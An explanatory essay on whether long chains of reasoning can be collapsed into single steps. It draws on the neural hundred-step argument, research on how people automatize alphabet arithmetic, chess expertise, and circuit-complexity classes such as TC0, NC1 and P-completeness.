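# Turning long chains of reasoning into single steps: what learning, architecture and compute can do

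## What counts as a step, and the dispute about removing steps

People solve many problems in steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Long multiplication works this way, and so does working out what follows if a chess opponent takes the bishop. Computer programs also work in steps, as do language models, the AI systems that produce text, which often reach a better answer if they write out their working first. But the problem does not always determine how many steps are needed. A practised reader recognises at a glance a word that a beginner spells out letter by letter. For any kind of reasoning, one can therefore ask whether a system built or trained differently could do it in one step, or whether more computing power can only run the same steps faster or run more of them. The answer affects how quickly AI systems can act and what they cost to run. It also matters to anyone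 who hopes to supervise such a system by reading the steps it writes.

### Steps, serial depth and total work

To multiply 47 by 86 on paper, a person multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, multiplies 47 by 80 to get 3,760, and adds the results to get 4,042. Someone who remembers the answer recalls it in one step. Someone with a calculator presses a few keys, and for them the multiplication is also one operation, though inside the chip the signals pass through a long series of logic gates.

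From here on, a step means an operation that a given machine performs as a unit, so the number of steps depends on the machine. For a person who has learnt the times table, "six sevens are forty-two" is one step. A child who has not learnt it must add up the sevens, which takes five steps.

With the unit settled, there are still two different things to count. Total work is the number of all operations, whether they run one after another or at the same time. Serial depth is the length of the longest series of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Suppose that in 47 × 86 each one-digit product counts as a step, and so does each column of the final addition, carries included. The paper method then has a total work of eight: four products and four columns. Several people could share it, one to each row and another adding up. But the carries force an order on them:

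- 4 × 6 waits for the carry from 7 × 6;
- the tens column waits for a digit from that product;
- the hundreds column waits for the carry out of the tens;
- the thousands column waits for the carry out of the hundreds.

That makes five steps in series, and no number of helpers will get this procedure below five.

The gap between the two counts is often far larger. Adding up a thousand numbers takes 999 additions. One person keeping a running total does them in series, so the serial depth is 999. Five hundred people can finish in ten rounds by each adding one pair, then adding the resulting sums in pairs until one remains. They still do 999 additions in total, and nobody adds any faster.

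Serial depth is primarily a property of a procedure. The depth of a problem is the smallest depth of any procedure that solves it. This is much harder to establish, because it involves a claim about procedures that nobody has thought of yet. Complexity theorists approach it by studying idealised circuits of logic gates. Much confusion comes from people who measure the depth of a procedure and report it as the depth of the problem.

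### What a neural network does in one pass

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, which represents the strength of that connection, adds up the products and passes on a number based on the sum. The psychologist David Rumelhart stressed in *The Architecture of Mind* that nearly all the knowledge in such a system lies in the connections, rather than in a separate store of facts that a processor consults. Training adjusts the weights, which then directly determine what the network does with an input.

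Most modern networks arrange their units in layers. The units within a layer can be computed at the same time because none depends on another's result, but each layer can be computed only after the one before it. The number of units in a layer is its width. Extra width increases the network's total work but hardly increases its serial depth, while extra layers increase both. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output.

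A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It makes one forward pass for each token it writes, and the new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A chain of thought is text the model writes before its answer and reads back in this way. A direct answer is one it gives without a chain of thought.

A model with a hundred layers computes a one-token direct answer through a hundred layers in series. If the same model first writes a thousand tokens of working, the series can be a hundred thousand layers long, because every pass can build on what the earlier passes wrote. Someone who reports that a model solved a puzzle "in one step" usually means in one forward pass. That pass is a hundred steps if each layer counts as one, and more if the sequential operations within each layer are counted separately.

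### The hundred-step argument

The best-known argument that much intelligent activity needs little serial depth comes from neuroscience. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard put it forward in 1982, and *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) later restated it as follows. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond. At five milliseconds each, a hundred neural responses fit one after another into half a second, so the brain names a picture in about a hundred time steps. The best AI programs of the day for such tasks were much less general and needed millions of steps.

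Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, had already called this small number of sequential steps the most obvious constraint that biology places on theories of thought. Rumelhart extended the constraint to memory retrieval, speech processing and understanding a sentence, which all take about a second. On this view, the brain makes up for its slow parts by having a great many of them work together.

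Feldman and colleagues illustrate how that could work with a model of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two opposite corners can appear to be in front. The model has 26 units and 138 links. Some units stand for the orientation of a corner, others for which of two corners is nearer, and two for the competing readings of the whole cube. Compatible units excite each other and incompatible ones inhibit each other, so the network settles into one reading. In people, switching between readings takes less than half a second and changes every local judgement about the drawing. A program that revised those judgements one at a time, on parts as slow as neurons, could hardly finish in that time.

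The philosopher Ron Mallon raises two objections to the argument in a set of lecture notes. First, the number of steps depends on how much one includes in a step. Pressing "print" is one step for the user but a great many for the machine. Second, a program that works with explicit symbols and rules can also do many things at once, so the timing of neurons does not by itself favour neural networks over such programs. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the leading defenders of the symbolic view, made a related reply, which Chater and Oaksford quote. They held that the constraint excludes only an "absurd" hypothesis about how the brain implements its cognitive architecture.

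These objections weaken the conclusion that the mind has no symbols in it, but they weaken the narrower point about depth much less. The hundred steps are taken by neurons, so however we describe the process at a higher level, the series of physical steps cannot be much longer than the time allows. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) concluded that a standard interpreter, which fetches and carries out stored instructions one by one, would be too slow by many orders of magnitude.

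The argument covers only acts that take about a second or less. A person who thinks about a proof for ten minutes has time for over a hundred thousand neural responses in series, and the argument gives no reason to think the person could do without those responses. It also leaves out the years of practice in which people learnt to recognise pictures and nouns.

A brain also can't always reduce the number of steps by using more neurons in parallel. Feldman points out that each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain. A separate unit for every possible line between two points on the retina would let the brain detect any line in one step, but this would take a million times a million, or 10<sup>12</sup>, units. The whole brain has only about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons.

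### Faster, more numerous, or better

If much of human thought is already wide and shallow, a machine might do in a single wide step what still takes people a long chain of steps. Whether that is possible is part of an older dispute about what it could mean for a machine to be more intelligent than a person.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Three short entries on the Effective Altruism Forum give his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical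 human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom had leaned towards quality in a 2009 essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, which suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing speed and memory, though they are harder to predict.

The first two forms correspond fairly closely to serial depth and total work. A speed superintelligence finishes a long series of steps sooner, while a collective one does more steps at the same time, which helps only to the extent that the task splits into independent parts. One fast worker can do the work of many slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but adding slow workers can't make up for their lack of speed on a task where each step depends on the last.

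Quality is the form of superintelligence that would cover removing steps altogether, but some people doubt that it is a separate form. They start from the Church–Turing thesis, that a very simple machine with a paper tape and a short table of rules can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can. A person with enough paper can follow such a table, and so can carry out any algorithm, including whichever one the superintelligence runs. The person will be slower and will need somewhere to write things down, but those are differences of speed and memory, so the doubters conclude that quality reduces to the other two forms.

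The premise is sound. A network with a hundred billion weights performs roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person who did one every ten seconds, without sleep, would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single token. A hundred billion people could do it in a matter of days, since most of the operations within a layer can be done at the same time. A chain of thought of ten thousand tokens would still take them decades, and adding more people would not help, because each token depends on the ones before it. Describing all of these cases as "only a difference of speed" obscures the distinction between work that can be divided among many people and work that must be done in sequence.

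The argument leaves out the difference between speed and method. A processor that runs twice as fast halves the time of every task, but the saving from a better method depends on the task and its size, so no single speed-up factor can reproduce it. Sorting a list of *n* items by comparing each with every other takes about *n*² comparisons, while better methods take about *n* log₂ *n*. For ten items this is 100 against 33, a saving nobody would notice. For a million items it is a trillion against twenty million, or fifty thousand times fewer. A better sorting method is no use for finding one name in an unsorted list, since one may still have to look at every entry.

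Sometimes the change is sudden. Suppose someone wants to split the members of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups, and needs a split at least 85% as good as the best one. If the available quick method guarantees only 80%, they may need an enormous search. A new quick method that guarantees 86% makes that search unnecessary, but it changes nothing for someone who needs only 80%.

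Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a different answer to the universality argument. He discusses it through Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, where a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky observes that some people try and fail to understand linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never bored, they could simulate by hand a machine that simulates the mathematician John von Neumann. They still would not understand linear algebra, because the representations needed would be on the machine's tape and not in their brain.

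Two practical difficulties support the same conclusion. The person with the paper must already have the right algorithm, and finding it may be the hard part. They must also avoid mistakes. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. They can check and repeat their work, but that adds steps.

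The universality argument is right about what people can compute in principle, but it implies very little about how many dependent steps they need. Anyone who denies that a task's steps can be removed must show that no better method exists for that task. Some tasks gain nothing from changing the method, so people who expect the steps to go must also produce a better method, or at least a reason to believe one exists.

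### Serial time against more compute

Yudkowsky also gives the fullest informal account of why depth should be considered separately. He defines time as a resource as the ability of events to happen one after another, which he calls "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity and told others about it. He also notes that Intel could have hired more researchers without bringing out new generations of chips twice as fast, presumably because the most valuable discoveries had to build on earlier ones.

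Computers can carry out far more steps in series than brains can. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor gets through about 10<sup>14</sup> serial events in a day, while a brain limited to a hundred steps a second manages fewer than ten million. For comparison, a conversation with one remark every five seconds, continued without a pause for 150,000 years, would be about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks long.

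Yudkowsky's chess examples show that the raw total of computation is a poor predictor of performance. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people, who voted on their moves with advice from five strong players. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but it lost after 62 moves. Yudkowsky concedes that the example is much weaker because Kasparov was reading the team's forum during the game. Kasparov also stayed competitive against IBM's computer Deep Blue while examining about two moves a second. Yudkowsky gives two billion for Deep Blue; the usual figure is 200 million positions, which is still vastly more than Kasparov examined. Evidently his brain could apply a great deal of parallel pattern recognition to each move, an ability that expert players build up over years. The same brain would lose to a pocket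 calculator at multiplying large numbers, because parallel computation helps a person only when they have some way to apply it to the task.

Yudkowsky thought hardware speed was unlikely to be a key factor in the growth of machine intelligence, partly because the serial speed of chips had barely risen since 2004. He expected the first AI systems designed by people to carry "a huge excess burden of serial difficulty", meaning that many chains would be longer than they need to be, and that better algorithms or larger hardware could then shorten them. He judged this plausible but had no measurement to support it.

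In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computation have beaten, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge. His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers tried to build their ideas of how people think into their programs. This helped for a while, but simpler methods run at a larger scale later did better. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to him to scale without limit.

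Sutton's essay leaves the question of steps open, though people sometimes cite it as settling the matter in favour of brute force. It covers both search and learning, which treat a chain of steps in opposite ways. Search does its computation when the question arrives, by trying out moves and replies, while learning does most of it beforehand. Sutton mentions that Go programs learnt a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, by playing against themselves. This estimate can replace much of the playing-out that a program would otherwise do during a game. Someone who accepts all of Sutton's history still can't tell from it whether extra computation will shorten the chain for a particular task or just allow more steps. The essay also includes a useful warning that methods of this kind find good approximations, which may be enough for a Go player but not for someone who wants the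 last digit of a product.

### Questions to put to a claim

Suppose, then, that someone claims that a system does in one step what people do in many. Before accepting or rejecting it, a reader should ask:

- What is the unit? One forward pass, one key press and one act of recall are all single steps to somebody.
- Who showed that the task needs many steps? The usual human procedure may be long only because people have slow neurons and a small working memory, or because nobody has looked for a shorter one.
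- Has the number of dependent steps fallen, or does the system run the same series faster, or run many series side by side?
- Where did the work go? It may have moved into training, into a stored table of answers, or into tokens that the system writes and the user never sees.
- Is the answer the same as that of the long procedure on every input? A method with fewer dependent steps for which this holds is an exact shortcut. A pattern that gives the right answer only on inputs like those in training is a spurious shortcut, and on a familiar test the two can look identical.
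- What happens when the problem grows? A network with a fixed number of layers has the same depth in one pass for a sum with three-digit numbers as for one with three hundred digits. If accuracy collapses somewhere in between, the system was never doing the whole task in one step.

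## How people come to do in one step what they once did in many

A young child works out 4 + 3 by counting on from four ("five, six, seven"), while most adults seem to know the answer already. Response times suggest that practice has shortened the chain of steps. Each extra unit in the smaller number adds about 400 milliseconds to a six-year-old's answer but only about 20 to an adult's, according to figures that Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues cite in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval*. These figures don't show what happened in the years between, so psychologists use a task that adults have to begin by counting and can then practise in a laboratory.

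### Alphabet arithmetic

In alphabet arithmetic, people judge equations such as A + 2 = C, which is true because C comes two letters after A. To check E + 5 = K, a beginner counts F, G, H, I, J, sees that J is not K and answers "false". Each letter depends on the one before, so the serial depth of the count equals the addend (the number added). In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) reports that beginners take about a second plus 400 to 500 ms for every letter they count.

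Logan had eight participants practise judging whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. The equations used ten letters and the addends 2, 3, 4 and 5. There were 80 of them, half false, and participants saw each one 72 times over 12 sessions. Logan and Klapp later published the experiment in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic* (1991). In the first session, response time rose by 486 ms for each unit of the addend. By the twelfth, it rose by only 45 ms, so adding five took hardly longer than adding two. We would expect this if participants were recalling the answers, since there is no obvious reason for recall to take longer when the addend is larger.

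In a thirteenth session the participants worked with ten letters they had not practised, and the slope went back up to about 400 ms, so 12 sessions on A to J had made them hardly any faster at counting through K to T. Logan and Klapp also found that people who memorised just six of the facts, without practising counting, became equally automatic at them in a single session.

### A race between counting and memory

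According to Logan's instance theory, people store a separate memory, or instance, each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, they start counting and recalling all the stored instances at the same time, and use whichever answer comes first. They get faster with practice because each repetition adds an instance, and the more instances there are, the sooner the first one is usually recalled. Neither counting nor the recall of any single instance gets faster.

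Logan proves that, for a broad class of distributions of recall times, the winner's average time *T* follows a power curve:

*T* = *a* + *bN*<sup>−*c*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of times the problem has come up, *a* is the time that practice cannot remove, *b* is the time that practice can save, and *c* is the rate of learning. For true equations with an addend of 2, the best-fitting curve has *a* = 384 ms, *b* = 2,052 ms and *c* = 0.317. On this curve, the response time falls from 2.4 seconds at the first presentation to 0.9 seconds at the seventy-second, with about two-thirds of that saving coming within the first eight presentations. In Logan's simulations of the race, the original procedure won only 21% of the time after 16 presentations.

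The curve fits the addend 5 problems badly, because response times on them dropped suddenly after about 24 presentations. Several participants said they had deliberately memorised these problems because they were the hardest. Logan, when trying out the task, had remembered E + 5 = J by thinking of the psychologist E. J. Gibson.

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, argues that people choose either calculation or recall at the start of each problem and cannot complete both at once, so the two do not race. Participants learnt a made-up operation in which they solved 4 # 17 by subtracting 4 from 17 to get 13, adding 1 to get 14, and adding 17 to get 31. By about the sixtieth time they met a problem, they answered it entirely from memory. Their response times followed one power curve while they calculated and another once they remembered, and no single curve fitted the whole of practice.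 On this account, one act of recall still replaces a chain of steps. Rickard treats each step of the calculation as an act of recall too, so practice reduces three acts of recall to one.

A single step for a person is still a long series of steps for neurons. In Logan's alphabet experiment, the fastest average times were about 0.8 seconds, including reading the equation and pressing a key. That is long enough for about 160 neural responses, one after another.

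### Merging rules instead of storing answers

On a rival account, practice changes the procedure itself. In John Anderson's theory of skill, a forerunner of the ACT-R model of the mind, people apply if–then rules one after another. When two rules regularly follow each other, learning can merge them into a single rule that does what both did. If every pass through a task merged all neighbouring pairs, eight steps would become four, then two, then one. Soar, a computer model of the mind developed by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, uses a similar mechanism called chunking. When Soar has no rule for choosing what to do, it works out an answer and stores a new rule that directly links the result to the features it relied on.

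The two accounts seem to predict different things about new problems. A stored answer helps only with the problem it answers, while a merged rule should work wherever its conditions hold. For example, someone who used to solve 3*x* + 5 = 20 in two written lines may learn to subtract the five and divide by three without a pause, and can then solve 7*x* + 2 = 30 the same way.

Logan thinks people are unlikely to merge steps in alphabet arithmetic. They switched from counting in ones to remembering answers, without learning to count in twos and then in fours along the way, and what they learnt was little use on new letters. The poor transfer is weaker evidence against merging than it looks, because a merged rule can be just as narrow as a stored answer. To solve A + 2 by counting, a person uses the facts that B follows A and that C follows B. A rule that merges those two steps has to include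 both facts, so it amounts to "for A + 2, answer C" and doesn't help with K + 2. Logan accepts that several rival theories, including Anderson's, can also predict learning tied to particular items.

The algebra rule stays general because it doesn't change the arithmetic. The practised solver still has to subtract before dividing, and saves only the time spent deciding what to do next and writing it down. To shorten the arithmetic as well, the solver would have to remember something about those particular numbers or find a better method. Rickard's operation has a better method: double the second number and subtract one less than the first, so that 4 # 17 becomes 34 − 3. The doubling and the "one less" don't depend on each other, so the serial depth falls from three to two for every pair of numbers. But the participants' learning was highly specific to the problems they had practised, so practice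 evidently didn't lead them to a general shortcut of this kind.

Rickard and Bourne (1996) found similarly narrow learning in multiplication and division, where practice carried over only to problems with exactly the same elements. But people also learn something general. In *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy*, 137 children practised a set of items twenty times. New items then slowed them down substantially, but they were still slightly faster than when they started.

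### Whether people stop counting

Thevenot and colleagues repeated the alphabet experiment in 2020 with 19 people and 25 sessions. From the sixth session on, participants answered the +5 problems faster than the +4 problems. This flattened the overall slope, so the researchers also calculated it without the +5 problems. The slopes below are in milliseconds per unit of the addend.

| Experiment | Session 1 | Session 12 | Session 25 |
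|---|---|---|---|
| Logan and Klapp, all addends | 486 | 45 | – |
| Thevenot and colleagues, all addends | 472 | 163 | 108 |
| Thevenot and colleagues, without +5 | 536 | 286 | 217 |

Thevenot and colleagues estimate that Logan and Klapp's final slope would be about 125 ms without the +5 problems, roughly the speed at which people recite the alphabet in their heads. People also differed widely, which the averages did not show. Six of the 19 came to answer +5 problems consistently faster than +4 problems, seven did so inconsistently, and six never did. Those last six still had a slope of 265 ms at the end. When a second experiment added +6 problems, the sudden drop in response time moved from +5 to +6. Thevenot and colleagues conclude that some people memorise the hardest problems, but that practice mostly makes counting faster.

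Another supposed sign of recall has come into question. A person who is counting could reject A + 5 = E on reaching E, without going on to F, the correct answer, so they should reject it sooner than A + 5 = G. The psychologist Jane Zbrodoff saw this difference early in training and took its later disappearance to mean that people had stopped counting. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021) argue in *Automatization through Practice* that the difference never reflected counting.

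A slope of 217 ms could mean that people were counting faster, or that they counted at their original speed on 40% of the problems and remembered the answers to the rest. Transfer is a better test, because faster counting should also help with new letters. Dewi and Thevenot (2022), in *Individual Differences in the Evolution of Counting*, found that people whose times still rose steadily with the addend transferred their skill in the first session with new problems. Those who had become quick on the largest addend showed transfer only after two such sessions.

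*Learning basic arithmetic* (2024) compared counting with rote learning, using an invented order of letters such as X, G, R, Q, D, in which G + 2 = Q. One group learnt the order and could count along it. The other did not know the order and had to memorise the equations. After three weeks both groups had stopped getting faster, but most people in the first group still took longer to add larger numbers.

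Evidence from ordinary addition supports counting less strongly. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, found that memory retrieval fitted their data better than automatic counting. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) combines the two. In its model, practice speeds up counting and strengthens memories, and the model uses whichever method it predicts will be quicker. It reproduces the finding that adults memorise larger problems first, which makes sense because memorising those saves the most counting.

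So part of the best-known laboratory evidence that a chain can become a single step may instead show the same chain running faster, with the same number of sequential steps.

### What a chess master sees

Chess players can't rely on stored answers in the same way, since most middle-game positions are new to them. To study what players store instead, Chase and Simon (1973) had a master, a strong amateur and a beginner each look at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three placed only three or four correctly.

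The master therefore did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that masters see the board as a few chunks, familiar groups of pieces such as a castled king behind its pawns. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. On this theory, a familiar chunk also brings plausible moves to mind, so the master has fewer alternatives to work through.

With larger samples, strong players do keep some advantage on random boards, a finding discussed in the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*. The theory can explain this, because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and people who know more patterns will spot more of them. The evidence is harder to reconcile with the theory's assumption that masters hold their chunks in short-term memory, where a distracting task should wipe them out. *Five Seconds or Sixty?*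 notes that such tasks have little effect and that masters can recall several boards shown one after another. Later versions of the theory put larger patterns, with slots for the details, in long-term memory.

Fast chess games test players' choice of moves more directly than memory tasks do. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) analysed blitz tournaments, in which players have five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the usual time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in the players' ordinary ratings. Most of the difference in skill between players therefore seems to remain when they have little time to calculate.

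But that figure measures how players rank against one another, and the ranking could stay the same even if they all played much worse. Grandmasters do make more and larger mistakes in faster games. Players also have some time to calculate in blitz. Five minutes for forty moves gives them seven or eight seconds a move, enough for Kasparov to examine about fifteen moves at his rate of two a second. Recognition, which chess networks also acquire through training, evidently makes the search much smaller without replacing it.

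### The price of a single step

Logan and Klapp's participants each judged 5,760 equations to learn 40 facts. Rote learning took much less practice, at six facts a session, but even at that rate the time needed grows quickly as the numbers get longer. Someone who learnt six products a day and forgot none would need nearly two years to learn the 4,095 different products of two two-digit numbers, ignoring the order of the factors. The 405,450 products of two three-digit numbers would take 185 years, while working out any one of them on paper takes only nine one-digit products and some addition. Memorising answers is worthwhile when a small set of problems keeps coming back, as with the times table.

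A chess pattern can be reused widely, because the same group of pieces can turn up in thousands of positions. Masters still need years to learn these patterns, and recognizing one helps them find good moves but doesn't guarantee the best one.

When people can't recall an answer, they can go back to the procedure. An adult who knows 4 + 3 by heart can still count it out, and Logan's participants went back to counting when the letters changed. They took longer on unfamiliar problems, whereas a network trained to answer at once may be less accurate on them.

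## Finding how many dependent steps a problem needs

With practice, people shorten a chain of steps mostly by memorizing answers, but there are soon too many answers to memorize. You can shorten some chains without memorizing anything, by grouping their steps differently. You can check on paper whether a chain allows this before using a neural network.

### Combining steps in pairs

Suppose someone shuffles a row of five cups eight times, and we want to know where each cup ends up. Each rearrangement is called a permutation, and we can write it as five digits that give, in order, the new places of the cups that were in places 1 to 5. For example, 23145 means that the cup in place 1 moves to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1, while the last two stay where they are.

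Most people would follow the cups one shuffle at a time. But two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle. If 12453 comes after 23145, the first cup goes to place 2 and stays there, the second goes to place 3 and then on to place 4, and so on for the rest, which gives 24153. Working this out is called multiplying the permutations. From left to right, eight permutations take seven multiplications, each of which needs the result of the one before. Four people working in pairs of shuffles need only three rounds:

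| Stage | Permutations |
|---|---|
| The eight shuffles | 23145, 12453, 31245, 12534, 21435, 13254, 32154, 12453 |
| After round 1 | 24153, 51234, 31524, 42135 |
| After round 2 | 13542, 14523 |
| After round 3 | 15324 |

The total work is still seven multiplications, but the serial depth falls from seven to three. Adding up a thousand numbers in pairs likewise reduces the depth without changing the total work. For a million shuffles, the depth would fall from 999,999 to 20. The method only requires that regrouping the shuffles leave the result unchanged, so it works even though swapping two of them usually changes the result.

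Carries in long addition work the same way, although on paper we work them out one at a time from right to left. If the two digits in a column add up to ten or more, the column sends a carry whatever arrives from the right. If they add up to eight or less, it never sends one, and if they add up to nine, it sends one only if one arrives. Two neighbouring columns taken together also behave in one of these three ways, so they can be combined in pairs too. Ten rounds of combining pairs are enough to find every carry in a thousand-digit sum.

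### When the combined step grows too large

In both examples, each step passes a state (the arrangement of the cups, or a carry) to the next. Each step is an update, a rule that gives the next state for every possible current state. Two updates in a row can always be combined into one, but this only helps if the combined update has a compact description that one can apply without repeating the original steps.

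One description that always exists is a table with an entry for every possible state. For a carry, the table has two entries. For a state of 20 bits (binary digits), it has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, which a computer can handle. Following one starting state through a thousand updates takes a thousand look-ups, while combining the thousand tables in pairs takes about a billion, because each combined table needs an entry for every state, including those that never come up. However, combining the tables reduces the serial depth from a thousand to ten. For a state of 100 bits, the table would have about 10<sup>30</sup> entries, too many for any computer to store.

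A chain with a large state can still collapse into a single step if its updates have a shorter description that stays short when they are combined. For example, suppose a savings account earns 1% a month and then receives a deposit of 50, so the monthly update is "multiply by 1.01 and add 50". Two months make "multiply by 1.0201 and add 100.50", and any number of months can be described by two such numbers, however large the balance. Or suppose each new bit of a 100-bit state is the parity of some of the old bits (whether the number of ones among them is odd). A 100-by-100 grid of zeros and ones then describes any series of such updates, so 10,000 bits replace the 10<sup>30</sup> entries.

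"Square the number and add one" behaves differently. Doing it twice gives *x*<sup>4</sup> + 2*x*<sup>2</sup> + 2, and doing it thirty times gives a polynomial whose highest power is about a billion. "Square and add one, thirty times" is a shorter description, but following it still means carrying out all thirty steps.

This explains why some chains collapse and others are not known to. It cannot prove that a chain will never collapse, because the chain may have a compact description that nobody has found.

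### Four classes of problems

Complexity theorists sort problems by the circuits that solve them. A circuit consists of gates, which compute simple functions such as AND, OR and NOT of the input bits or the outputs of earlier gates. Its size is the number of gates, which corresponds to total work, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to serial depth. The sorting depends on how fast size and depth grow with the length *n* of the input.

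Theorists allow the size to grow polynomially, like *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>, but not exponentially, like 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Without that limit, depth would tell us nothing, because a circuit with a separate gate for every possible input can answer any question in about three layers. It would be a table of answers again, and for an input of 100 bits it would be just as impossible to build. Four classes matter here, each contained in the next:

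- **TC0**: polynomial-size circuits whose depth does not grow with *n*. A gate may have any number of inputs, and majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1, are allowed.
- **NC1**: polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows in proportion to log *n*.
- **NC**: the same, except that the depth may grow like any fixed power of log *n*. For an input of a million bits, log<sub>2</sub> *n* is about 20 and its square about 400.
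- **P**: problems that an ordinary program solves in a polynomial number of steps, one after another.

In *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC*, Limaye and Husfeldt (2026) suggest thinking of NC simply as the class of problems with efficient parallel algorithms.

Addition is in TC0 and does not need majority gates. A carry reaches a column if some column to its right produces one and every column in between propagates it. A thousand-digit sum has about half a million pairs of columns to check, and a circuit can check them all at once. Long multiplication also requires counting, which majority gates can do in constant depth, so it is in TC0 as well. Computing 47 × 86 therefore does not require the five serial steps used in the pen-and-paper method.

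### Three cups and five cups

Products of permutations are harder to classify, and the depth they need depends on the number of cups. Three cups need only constant depth, because two rounds of counting handle a series of shuffles of any length. If the cups sit at the corners of a triangle, every shuffle is a turn by zero, one or two places, sometimes followed by a flip of the triangle. A flip reverses the direction of later turns. In the first round, the circuit counts the flips before each shuffle, for all shuffles at once, and reverses a shuffle's turn if its count is odd. In the second round, it adds up the turns and counts all the flips.

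A group is a set of moves that includes every combination of its members and a way to undo each one. It is solvable if it can be built from layers, with the order of moves making no difference within each layer. Computing a product of moves in any finite solvable group is in TC0. The smallest group that is not solvable is A5, the 60 rearrangements of five cups that take an even number of swaps.

In the 1980s, David Barrington showed what makes five cups different, using a method that makes a series of shuffles act as an AND gate. The first four shuffles in the table above illustrate it. The third, 31245, undoes the first, and the fourth, 12534, undoes the second. Done in order, the four produce 13542, which moves three cups. If the first and third are left out, the second and fourth cancel, and if the second and fourth are left out, the first and third cancel. So if one input bit decides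 whether to include the first and third shuffles, and another decides whether to include the second and fourth, the cups end up in a different order only when both bits are 1.

The result moves three cups in a cycle, just as 23145 does, so it can be used inside a larger AND gate, and that gate inside a still larger one. In a solvable group this nesting soon fails because the result always leaves every cup in place. A similar construction gives NOT. A polynomially long product in A5 can therefore simulate any circuit of logarithmic depth. If someone found a constant-depth method for A5, every problem in NC1 would have one, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Theorists call such a problem NC1-complete. Another example is evaluating a logical formula given the values of its variables.

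Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, which would mean that no constant-depth circuit can multiply a series of permutations in A5. But multiplying a million permutations takes only 20 rounds, and each doubling of the series adds just one more, so a machine with a fixed but moderate depth can handle any series it is likely to get. Some papers on neural networks call the problem "inherently serial" because of the constant-depth limit, but "beyond constant depth" is a less misleading name.

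It makes sense to reserve the term "inherently serial" for the stronger claim that no polynomial-size circuit solves a problem with depth growing as a power of log *n*. For a problem in P, that means it lies outside NC.

### P-completeness

The standard candidate for an inherently serial problem is circuit evaluation, which means finding a circuit's output from its description and input bits. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order. The state is then the set of all gate values found so far, which can run to millions of bits, and nobody knows a compact way to combine the updates.

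Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that evaluating a circuit is as hard to parallelise as any problem in P. Any program that runs for a polynomial number of steps can be rewritten as a circuit, and the rewriting itself takes little depth. A shallow method for evaluating circuits would therefore give a shallow method for every problem in P. Problems in P with this property are called P-complete, and theorists have since found many of them.

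If the chain of steps for one P-complete problem could be reduced to polylogarithmic depth (a power of log *n*), the same would be true for every problem in P, and NC would equal P. P-completeness does not prove that the chain is necessary, because NC and P might be equal.

A P-complete problem can have very simple rules. Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in steps. At each step, a cell that is 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, and a cell that is 1 becomes 0 only if both its neighbours are 1. Patterns that move along the row can carry signals and interact. Researchers have used them to build a computer, which makes predicting a cell's value many steps ahead P-complete.

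In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) write that predicting such a cell requires simulating every row in sequence. That goes beyond what P-completeness implies. After ten rows, a cell depends on only 21 cells of the starting row, so a table with 2<sup>21</sup> entries, about two million, covers ten rows in one look-up. A thousand rows then take a hundred look-ups in sequence. Tables for longer jumps soon become too large to build, since one covering fifty rows would need 2<sup>101</sup> entries, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. But a P-complete chain can be shortened tenfold, and the theory does not rule out a depth that grows like the square root of *n*.

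| Problem | Smallest of the four classes known to contain it | What a smaller class would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying two numbers | TC0 | – |
| Products in a solvable group | TC0 | – |
| Products in A5, evaluating a formula | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 |
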